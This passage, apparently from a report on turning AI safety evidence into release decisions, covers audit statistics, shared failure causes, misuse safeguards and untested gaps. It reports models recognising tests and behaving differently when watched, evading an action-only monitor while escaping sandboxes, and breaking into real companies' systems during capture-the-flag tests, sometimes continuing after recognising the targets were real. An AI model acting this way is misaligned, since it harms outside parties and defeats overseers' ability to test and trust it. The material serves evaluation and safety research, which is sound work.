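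These rates measure different things, and none can replace the 20% in the invented example. The 20% is the probability that a *dangerous* assistant would recognise the audit and behave well throughout. A model may wonder whether it is being tested and still behave the same way. If the 20% were instead 96%, the clean audit would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.7%.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this weakens a clean result much more than a bad one. During a test by the institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software, and in replays it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly,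 that an attack would harm real people.

### A second clean test

Suppose an outside evaluator runs another 3,000 sessions on the invented assistant, using different scenarios, and also finds no severe act. After the first audit, with a 20% chance of recognition, the assistant had a 2.6% probability of being dangerous.

A dangerous assistant passes each test with probability 0.24. If recognising one test makes it no more likely to recognise the other, it passes both with probability 0.24<sup>2</sup>, or just under 0.06, and the posterior probability that the assistant is dangerous falls to 0.6%. If it always recognises either both tests or neither, it passes both with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.050<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.202, and the posterior is 2.2%.

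The truth is probably between these, and depends on how likely an assistant that recognised the first test is to recognise the second.

| Chance of recognising the second test after recognising the first | Posterior after two clean tests |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 1.8% |
| 100% (fully shared) | 2.2% |

A model that recognizes one evaluation as a test can be more likely to recognize the other, even if their scenarios differ. For example, both evaluators might use the same simulation software, with the same implausibly tidy folders and invented company names. Without evidence on whether the evaluations share such cues, the developer should use 2.2%.

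### How to look for shared causes

The developer can begin by listing what each result depends on and looking for anything that appears more than once. For the invented assistant, the list might include these:

| Possible shared cause | Results it could affect |
|---|---|
| The assistant recognises tests | Alignment audit, permissions, honesty |
| One AI model grades the transcripts | Alignment audit, honesty |
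| One simulated office supplies the files and email | Alignment audit, permissions |
| The logging software cuts off long sessions | Alignment audit, permissions, honesty |
| The same experts decided which attacks were realistic | Misuse trial, attacks on safeguards |

Results can also share a mundane technical cause of failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company whose verification tool stopped reading 74 web addresses at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Any later check of those records, by any method, would have used incomplete copies. Ghanem and Al-Bander also advise recording the configuration actually running, because one package of safety rules had loaded without most of its rules. If an auditor will not disclose which components it uses, they limit its grade for technical independence to 1 out of 3.

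A list shows where failures could be shared but not how often they are. The developer can measure that by planting known faults and counting those that more than one reviewer misses. Suppose it puts a severe act into each of 200 transcripts, and two AI graders each miss 20. If their errors were independent, they would miss about two of the same transcripts. If they both miss ten, the correlation is 0.44 and the pair is equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. The estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones, and Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a separate estimate for each kind of fault, with panels of at least three reviewers.

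Agreement between graders on ordinary transcripts, where nobody knows the right answer, is much weaker evidence. Some advocates of N-version programming proposed testing software by running two versions and accepting any answer they agreed on. Knight and Leveson note that earlier experiments tested this way and could therefore have missed errors that both versions made.

Test recognition is harder to measure because the developer has no naturally dangerous assistant to experiment on. The developer could train a model to misbehave only when it detects no sign of a test, then run both audits on that model. Among cases where the model recognises the first audit, the share where it also recognises the second would give an estimate for the table of posteriors. The estimate would be rough because the trained model might respond to different clues from a naturally dangerous one.

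### What diverse methods can and cannot buy

Using different people or suppliers helps less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a beta factor of 0.46 from Kohli's judges, roughly ten times the highest value expected for diverse electronics under the engineering standard.

Changing the method usually helps more than changing the model. A fixed program that compares every file the assistant changed with a list of permitted files doesn't share a model family with the assistant, and its result doesn't depend on whether the assistant recognised the test. It will still miss anything absent from its records, and if its author misunderstood which files were off limits, everyone else who worked from the same list may have made the same mistake.

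Even methods that look different can weaken together as models improve. One monitor might read a model's written reasoning while another checks only its actions. In the British institute's tests, as 凤凰网 reports, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. This gives the first monitor less to read. Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected simulated sandbox without alerting an action-only monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.

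Knight and Leveson observe that hardware engineers work out how their components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than leaving diversity to chance. For the invented assistant, the most likely shared cause of failure is that it recognizes tests, so a third simulated audit would be a poor use of money even if a third company ran it. The developer would learn more by checking a sample of real sessions from a small trial release with narrow permissions, where a dangerous assistant would have less reason to think it was being tested.

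## Deciding when a safeguard makes up for a weakness

A developer can often leave a dangerous capability in a model and add a *compensating control*, a safeguard that reduces the harm from a weakness without removing the weakness. The minimum rule doesn't account for such controls, so the invented assistant's overall score stayed at 0.30 however good its safeguards were.

As models improve, developers will more often have to decide whether a safeguard makes up for a weakness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and in a *control* case, that mitigations will stop people from misusing a capability it has. Once a model has the capability, the developer can only make a control case.

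Averaging the scores has the opposite problem, because a high honesty score can offset the capability score even though honesty does nothing to stop an attacker. The developer needs a way to decide which safeguards can make up for which weaknesses.

### What earns a safeguard credit

Chemical engineers use *layer of protection analysis* to decide whether safeguards make up for a weakness. They estimate how often an accident would still happen by multiplying the yearly frequency of an initiating fault by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed. They then compare the estimate with a target frequency, according to HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator.

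The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003) works through the example of a reactor in which high pressure could burst a column and start a fire. The engineers assume that the cooling water fails once in ten years. They credit four measures with a tenfold reduction each: control of ignition sources, automatic shut-off of the steam, an alarm that prompts an operator, and restricted access. They credit a relief valve with a hundredfold reduction. Multiplying these figures gives 0.1 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.01 accidents a year, or one in ten million years.

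High pressure can also start when the steam control loop fails, which the engineers again expect once in ten years. They counted the automatic shut-off as a safeguard against the previous cause, but they cannot count it here because it is part of what has failed. The estimate therefore rises to one accident in a million years.

Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from a process-safety consultancy, applies the same reasoning to people. If an operator's error starts the incident, a safeguard that needs action from that operator gets no credit. If several safeguards share a cause of failure, only one of them may count, and the cautious choice is to count the one most likely to fail.

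The British standard lists four characteristics that a safeguard must have to count as an *independent protection layer*. They also apply fairly directly to a misuse classifier.

| Characteristic | In a process plant | For a misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Engineers designed it to prevent or limit one hazardous event | It covers the requests that this kind of attack needs |
| Independent | It does not rely on the other layers | It works even if the assistant is willing to help |
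| Dependable | It does its job despite random faults and design faults | It holds against a persistent attacker |
| Auditable | Staff can test it regularly | Testers can check it again after every update |

The layer must also cut the risk at least a hundredfold. The invented assistant's safeguards fail against 2% of attacks, so they cut the risk only fiftyfold and would not qualify. The developer can still include them in the calculation at their measured failure rate, just as the engineers included four tenfold measures.

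### The misuse calculation

Suppose someone makes one attempt to get past the assistant's safeguards. The attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and 70% of people with the unprotected model can complete the dangerous proxy task. The probability that this person completes the task with the assistant's help is 0.02 × 0.70, or 1.4%.

The developer can now replace the separate capability and safeguard scores with one score for the misuse pathway, 1 − 0.014 = 0.986. The lowest score is then 0.90, for honesty, instead of 0.30, so the developer no longer focuses on a capability it has already contained.

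But an attacker who fails once can try again. With 50 independent, undetected attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, and the residual is about 45%. The pathway score falls to 0.55, which makes misuse the lowest result again. Against this attacker, the safeguards reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.6. To reduce it a hundredfold over 50 attempts, they would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 5,000.

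Account bans limit the number of attempts. If the developer permanently bans anybody after five blocked attempts, the chance of getting through before the ban is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%, and the residual is 6.7%. These figures hold only if the ban applies to the person. Somebody who could return nine times as a new customer would have 50 attempts again, so a ban does little without identity checks.

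Detection and response can still prevent harm after an attempt gets through. If the developer notices 80% of breaches and cuts off access before the person has finished, the remaining risk falls to 1.3%.

| What the attacker faces | At least one attempt gets through | Residual | Pathway score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 1.4% | 0.986 |
| 50 attempts, none detected | 64% | 45% | 0.55 |
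| A permanent ban after five blocked attempts | 9.6% | 6.7% | 0.93 |
| The same ban, and a timely response to 80% of breaches | 9.6% | 1.3% | 0.987 |

The last row assumes that the developer notices the breach by some means other than the classifier that missed it, and responds in time. If the task takes a week and the developer needs a month to respond, the residual goes back to 6.7%. If staff have to improvise under pressure, 80% is probably too hopeful, because the British Standards Institution gives a typical failure rate of 50% to 100% for people under stress, compared with 1% or less for trained people who are not under stress.

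All these figures assume that one breach gives the attacker everything the trial participants had. If the task instead needs five answers, each requiring its own breach, the chance of at least five successes in 50 attempts is about 0.3%, and the residual falls from 45% to 0.2%. Testers cannot tell which assumption is closer to the truth from the share of successful attacks. They would have to record how much useful help an attacker gets for a given amount of effort.

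### From attack results to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, builds its argument on that measurement. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, T, measured, for example, in deaths a year.

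Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a project would need. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours of effort to requests fulfilled.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for other weaknesses. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have been banned, the developer adds time to their record. A different team estimates how much time a user loses to a ban. The testers need to be at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices they represent. The developer pays them for success and gives them no shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release.

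An *uplift model* converts the curves into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of serious attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

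The model represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose an unprotected assistant would answer a novice's 100 requests over 50 days, giving the novice a 10% chance of success. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 100 days, the novice needs 150 days to reach that 10% chance.

Suppose that 40% of people who start would persist for 50 days but only 5% for 150, and that nobody succeeds sooner or gains by continuing longer. The chance of success per attempt falls from 4% to 0.5%. With one attempt a year and 1,000 deaths per success, expected deaths fall from 40 a year to 5. If 3 deaths a year were expected without any assistant, the protected assistant would add 2 expected deaths a year, which the developer would compare with T.

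Clymer and colleagues do not expect the estimate to stay valid after release, when far more people start looking for weaknesses. Their developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimate is below T, keeps testing while the assistant is in use, and corrects any dangerous deployment within a month, restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a method that completely defeats the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices partway through a project still needed time to finish it.

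The one-month limit is arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the new method does not change how many people try, which seems optimistic because news of a complete bypass could attract more people. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They concede that some of its assumptions are false, though they think all of them can be made conservative. Much of the evidence in their argument tree is "expert assessment".

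Even so, experts using the model have to give definite answers to questions that the 2% figure leaves out, such as how long people will keep trying. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible approaches. The case also covers only novices, so a developer worried about a well-funded team would need a separate case.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

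Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They share one set of weights, but Anthropic made a separate deployment decision for each, opening one to everybody and the other only to vetted users. A minimum rule that took its result from the capability score would have led to the same decision for both.

The model underlying Fable 5.1 is dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic reports in the system card that, with safeguards off, it wrote working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. In Fable 5.1, a *probe* that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a classifier. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that this system flags. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8.

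That conclusion rests on the classifiers' consistent response to the capability tests, in which nobody was trying to hide what they wanted. The evidence about determined attackers comes from separate work:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal bypass and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end in a working exploit, but its critical steps came from elsewhere.
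- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and for two of 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses.

These results are good but limited. Seventy-four hours is about two working weeks, and Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt as serious only if it lasts longer than two weeks. If Gray Swan's harmful queries were independent, no successes in 100 would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 3%, so that test alone could not establish a hundredfold reduction. Anthropic says the original Fable had thousands of hours of such testing before launch, but still suspects that no provider can yet achieve perfect resistance.

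If some breaches are inevitable, their severity matters as well as their number. The hypothetical developer's 2% figure counts trivial and catastrophic breaches equally. Anthropic rates a breach on how much capability it gives the attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing a similar shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

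Anthropic assumed, without settling the question, that the model had crossed its lower capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns help with known weapons. It applied the matching protections and judged the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". Once these protections are in place, Anthropic may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible as long as the protections work, but the case for deployment then depends more on the safeguard tests.

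Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, so the vetting of users has to make up for them. Biologists could apply for access at release, and Anthropic planned to admit cybersecurity specialists soon afterwards. Attacking a classifier doesn't test how well vetting works. For that, the developer would need to know how often vetting admits the wrong person and how quickly anybody would notice. Strong safeguards also have a drawback. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so its classifiers still block some harmless work, a problem that vetting partly relieves.

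### What a safeguard cannot make up for

A safeguard does not make up for a weakness if it relies on the property in doubt. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safeguard against misuse, but it works only if the model applies what it has learned. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A developer concerned about this cannot rely on the model to refuse harmful requests or report suspicious users. A separate classifier can help make up for the weakness, because it can block an answer that the model was willing to give.

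Many controls are only partly separate from the model they protect. Fable 5.1's probe, for example, reads activity inside the model, so further training could change the signals the probe relies on. The developer should test the probe and the model together after every update. If the developer can estimate how often both would fail together, it can use the beta factor to give the probe partial credit.

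Safeguards that act after a breach cannot make up for a weakness when the harm is fast and irreversible. Bans, repairs and restrictions on access can prevent a second attack, but they help with the first only if it takes longer than the response. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open question, and say their kind of case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests. For fast, irreversible harms, the developer should credit only the layers that act before the attacker gets help. In the invented example, that means using the 6.7% figure and ignoring the improvement to 1.3%.

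Theft of the model's weights is also irreversible, and the thief can run the model without the classifier, the bans or the monitoring. Those safeguards cannot offset weak security, however well they perform, so protection against theft needs its own pass/fail requirement.

If a model were stolen, only changes to the model itself would still offer protection. When a plant's existing layers of protection leave too much risk, the British Standards Institution advises engineers to consider inherently safer designs before adding another protective system. An AI developer could similarly remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to erase the dangerous knowledge after training. Neither method can dependably replace safeguards yet. Clymer and colleagues point out that filtering is difficult because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and that people can undo the effects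 of current erasure methods.

The hypothetical assistant's misuse safeguards also do not count as protection on the pathway to a vulnerable user's death, because they are designed to detect people seeking help with an attack, which this user is not doing.

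## Allowing for what was not measured

The invented developer still has no result for the assistant's effect on vulnerable users, and in practice this omission counts as a pass. The minimum of the five scores is the same as it would be if the sixth were perfect. Averaging the five gives the same result as if the sixth had scored 0.83, their average. In Bayesian updating, a missing test leaves the prior for that harm unchanged, if the developer recorded one. A safety case shows the gap only if it states the claim that lacks evidence.

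### Five ways to treat a gap

The table shows how five ways of handling the missing row change the assistant's average and its lowest score. The last column replaces the two misuse scores with the pathway score of 0.987, which depends on account bans and a timely response working as described earlier.

| Treatment of the missing row | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.83 | 0.90 |
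| Score it 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Carry the full range from 0 to 1 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0 to 0.90 |
| Set a prior in which every score from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely | 0.82 expected | 0.74 expected |
| Forbid the untested use | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Scoring a missing result as zero works as a rule for stopping a release, but it is a poor estimate, because an untested assistant has not failed. It also rewards a developer for running any test, since even a weak one will give a score above zero. Like a set of gates, the rule needs an agreed list of mandatory tests, because somebody can always think of another untested property.

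The range shows whether the missing test could change the outcome. If the developer requires every score to be at least 0.85, the outcome depends entirely on the missing result. If it requires an average of at least 0.60, the assistant passes even if the missing score is zero, which is a good reason not to use that average for this decision.

A prior lets the developer use what it knows from similar products. But the expected minimum of 0.74 doesn't show how likely the missing score is to be below 0.85. Under the same prior, that chance is 70%, and the developer should report it too.

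The developer doesn't need to test a use of the assistant if it can prevent that use. Instead of testing long personal conversations, it could offer the assistant only to companies, for office work, and end each conversation after 30 minutes. If 5% of long personal conversations continued anyway, exposure would fall by 95%, but nobody would know how much harm each remaining conversation did.

### A gap inside a tested dimension

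Even a dimension with a score may be incompletely measured if the testers never tried the conditions in which the model misbehaves. The clearest examples come from cybersecurity tests in 2026.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That review led to the discovery of the four cases of unauthorised access mentioned earlier.

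In all four, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
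| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

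By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. US congressman Greg Casar's office complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic later found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

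Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", though its system cards had described milder forms of the two problems it identified, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. But its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

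The invented developer's permission test could have the same gap. Suppose all 400 scenarios had a permitted solution, but 2% of real tasks don't, and the assistant exceeds its permissions in 30% of the tasks without one. The overall breach rate would rise only from 3% to about 3.5%, but the additional breaches might include most of the serious ones.

Closer study contradicted Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reasoned that everything they reached was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 incident from various points, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence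 was unambiguous.

The July incident at the British institute, AISI, is further evidence that the misconfiguration was not the whole cause. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two. The researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

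### What the new tests can show

Anthropic has since added scenarios based on the incidents to its standard pre-release tests. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lies outside the permitted area. In another, the model cannot finish a coding or data task without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment that contains it.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
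|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 has a perfect record in the sandbox test but commits a severe act in a third of runs in the other scenario. A developer that had run only the sandbox test would have seen no sign of the problem.

The percentages do not estimate how often the models would behave this way in real use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and nobody knows how often users give models tasks with no permitted solution. Every model that did severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

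The incidents also changed how developers run such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to confirm that the sandbox is sealed and that each exercise has a solution. Prompts must give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than describe the environment, because a description can be false. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the British institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

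Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk to "low" without waiting for a full explanation. It published the new rating in mid-August, almost four weeks before its analysis of the causes.

### When a test stops measuring

Some measurement gaps appear in areas that a developer used to measure well. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models without that ability get low scores. Once the test is saturated, a model just below the danger threshold is about as likely to get a high score as one far above it.

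Suppose a model that can automate AI research would score over 95% on a test with probability 0.98, and a model that cannot would do so with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.09, so a score of 97% would raise a 20% prior that a model has this ability to 21%, and the test no longer gives a reason for alarm or reassurance.

This happened to Anthropic's assessment of automated research. By February 2026 its models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR later criticised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one of the 16 never directly answered whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

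By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests could "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company's newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the internal Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

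CoBench can still distinguish between models, partly because Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model could reliably diagnose. But the 85% figure is a judgement about what the test means, and it can't yet be checked because no existing model could replace the staff. Diagnosing a known problem may also be easier than choosing which research to do. A developer that replaces a saturated test with a harder one therefore has to show again how the new test's scores relate to the danger.

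### Scope statements and expiry dates

A developer can make some gaps visible by attaching a scope statement to every result. Gilda and Gilda want each score labelled with its task domain, language, model type and date. For any record used as evidence, Ghanem and Al-Bander also ask whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the evaluators excluded and why. If nobody can answer these questions, the record supports no conclusion beyond what the evaluators directly observed.

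A search can find incidents only in the transcripts it covers. Anthropic's first search left out the transcripts that contained the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found nothing else as serious, but it could find only incidents that left those signs.

Safeguard results also need to state which traffic they cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran these exchanges over eleven months. The filters' test results, however good, did not apply to this traffic. Anthropic later changed the rating it had given in February to a worse one.

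For the invented alignment audit, a scope statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | This version of the assistant, with access to files, email and the web |
| Population | 3,000 simulated office sessions in English |
| Complete? | Yes, with full logs |
| Excluded | Long personal conversations, which need a different test; tasks with no permitted solution, which nobody had thought of |
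| Expires | After six months, or when the model, its tools or its safeguards change |

The last row is needed because evidence goes out of date. Gilda and Gilda suggest that a crowd worker's rating might remain valid for weeks, a controlled human study for months, and a formal proof indefinitely. They cite evidence that fixed benchmarks lose their value within six to twelve months, as the questions enter training data. When a result expires, its reliability falls to a floor that means "uncertain, not disproved", so an old pass is not treated as a failure.

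The paper acknowledges that teams might rerun a test only to renew its date, but says a rerun cannot lift its cap on weak kinds of evidence. The cap limits what teams gain by cheating but does not stop them from cheating. A model that has memorised a benchmark will pass it again, so a test should get a new date only if it is rerun with fresh questions.

An assessment that expires when the model changes is often more useful than one that expires on a set date. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) set out the conditions under which its analysis of Claude Opus 4 would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic also reissues its risk reports every few months, but a recent report can still rest on incomplete evidence. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 report, it did not know that an early version of the model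 had broken into outside systems a month earlier.

### Looking for pathways that nobody listed

Scope statements describe the limits of completed tests, so they are little help with a pathway to harm that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's risk report addresses this problem in Claim 7, which holds that pathways other than the eight the report considers add little risk.

Mowshowitz rejects that claim. He thinks a developer's ability to handle eight listed dangers is evidence that it can handle unlisted ones only if the eight resemble a *held-out test set*, meaning examples that played no part in designing the system. Anthropic built its defences with these eight in mind, so they are probably stronger against these dangers than against others.

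He also objects that the threat model leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work, which can be as harmful as sabotage. None of the eight pathways describes a model attacking unrelated companies during a test. The incidents are a reason to doubt that the people who wrote the list could foresee most of what their models would do, but the incidents do not refute Claim 7, which concerns catastrophic harm.

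A reviewer can test such a claim by asking a second team to list pathways without seeing the first list. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose an outside team lists six pathways for the invented assistant, and three of them are among the developer's four. The estimated total is 4 × 6 / 3, or eight. The two teams have found seven between them, so about one is still missing. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, and it is probably too low because people with similar training tend to think of the same dangers and overlook the same ones.

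In another test, the reviewer takes real incidents that the list's writers had not seen and checks whether each one fits a listed pathway. If ten out of ten fit, the list could still be missing up to 26% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. The reviewer would need 59 out of 59 to bring that below 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of incident that have already happened, and a catastrophe might follow a different pathway.

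Reviewers can also attack the developer's defences directly. A METR staff member examined Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. It is reassuring that none were as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, but a newcomer could still find several that were missing from Anthropic's list.

Some unlisted dangers will first appear as behaviour that nobody can explain. Anthropic's monitors look for particular problems, such as deception and sabotage, and skip steps in which the model does not use a tool. Mowshowitz suggests also flagging anything the monitor cannot interpret, and checking a small random sample of all activity so that none of it is entirely unwatched. A random sample would usually miss a single rare act, but it could reveal common behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

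### The chance that the argument is wrong

No search can prove that a list is complete, so some probability has to remain for a mistake in the argument itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula behind Strigini's earlier example of an argument that might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

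A risk report usually estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is 11 in a million, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the original argument's risk estimate tenfold, to 1 in 10 million, would reduce the total only to about 10 in a million.

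The correction matters most when an argument concludes that the risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that a particle accelerator might create a dangerous black hole, and reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. When the estimate is that small, practically all that is left to assess is the chance of an error in the reasoning.

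To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into its theory, model and calculations, and multiply the probabilities that each is adequate. For the clean audit, the theory is that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. The model is that sessions are independent and severe acts occur at a constant rate, and the calculation turns the count into a probability. A missing pathway is an error in the model of the total risk. If the developer gives the three parts probabilities of 95%, 97% and 99%, the argument has an 8.8% chance of being flawed. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk is about 89 in a million.

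These inputs are hard to estimate, but the historical record makes very small values implausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. The risk if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and the combined risk is almost proportional to it. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the combined risk in the first example would be about 101 in a million.

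Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when an argument puts the risk at 1 in a million, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw probably means the risk was understated. They add that although every argument could be flawed, a developer can still make progress by finding a second, independent argument, because it is less likely that both are wrong than that either one is.

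If the second argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. But if a flaw in the first argument raises the chance of a flaw in the second to 50%, perhaps because both rely on the same list of pathways, the total falls only to about 6 in a million.

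## Turning the combined evidence into a decision

Suppose the invented developer concludes that its assistant has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. The evidence doesn't show whether that is low enough to release the assistant. To decide, the developer also needs an *acceptance criterion*, a rule that states what score or level of risk is good enough.

### The break-even probability

The simplest criterion compares expected benefit with expected loss. Let p be the probability that the assistant is dangerous, B the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and L the expected loss from releasing it if it is dangerous. If holding back counts as zero, release is the better choice when:

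(1 − p)B − pL > 0

Moving the terms in p to the other side gives B > p(B + L), so the developer should release only if:

p < B / (B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the break-even probability is 1/100, or 1%.

L is the average loss from a dangerous assistant, not the worst loss it could cause. Suppose B is $1 million and a dangerous assistant would have a one in ten chance of causing a $990 million disaster. Then L is $99 million.

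B is easy to overstate, because the alternative to releasing a model today is usually releasing it later. Suppose B is a year's benefit, and the developer could wait a month and find out for certain whether the assistant is dangerous. Releasing now would then gain only a twelfth of B, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.08%.

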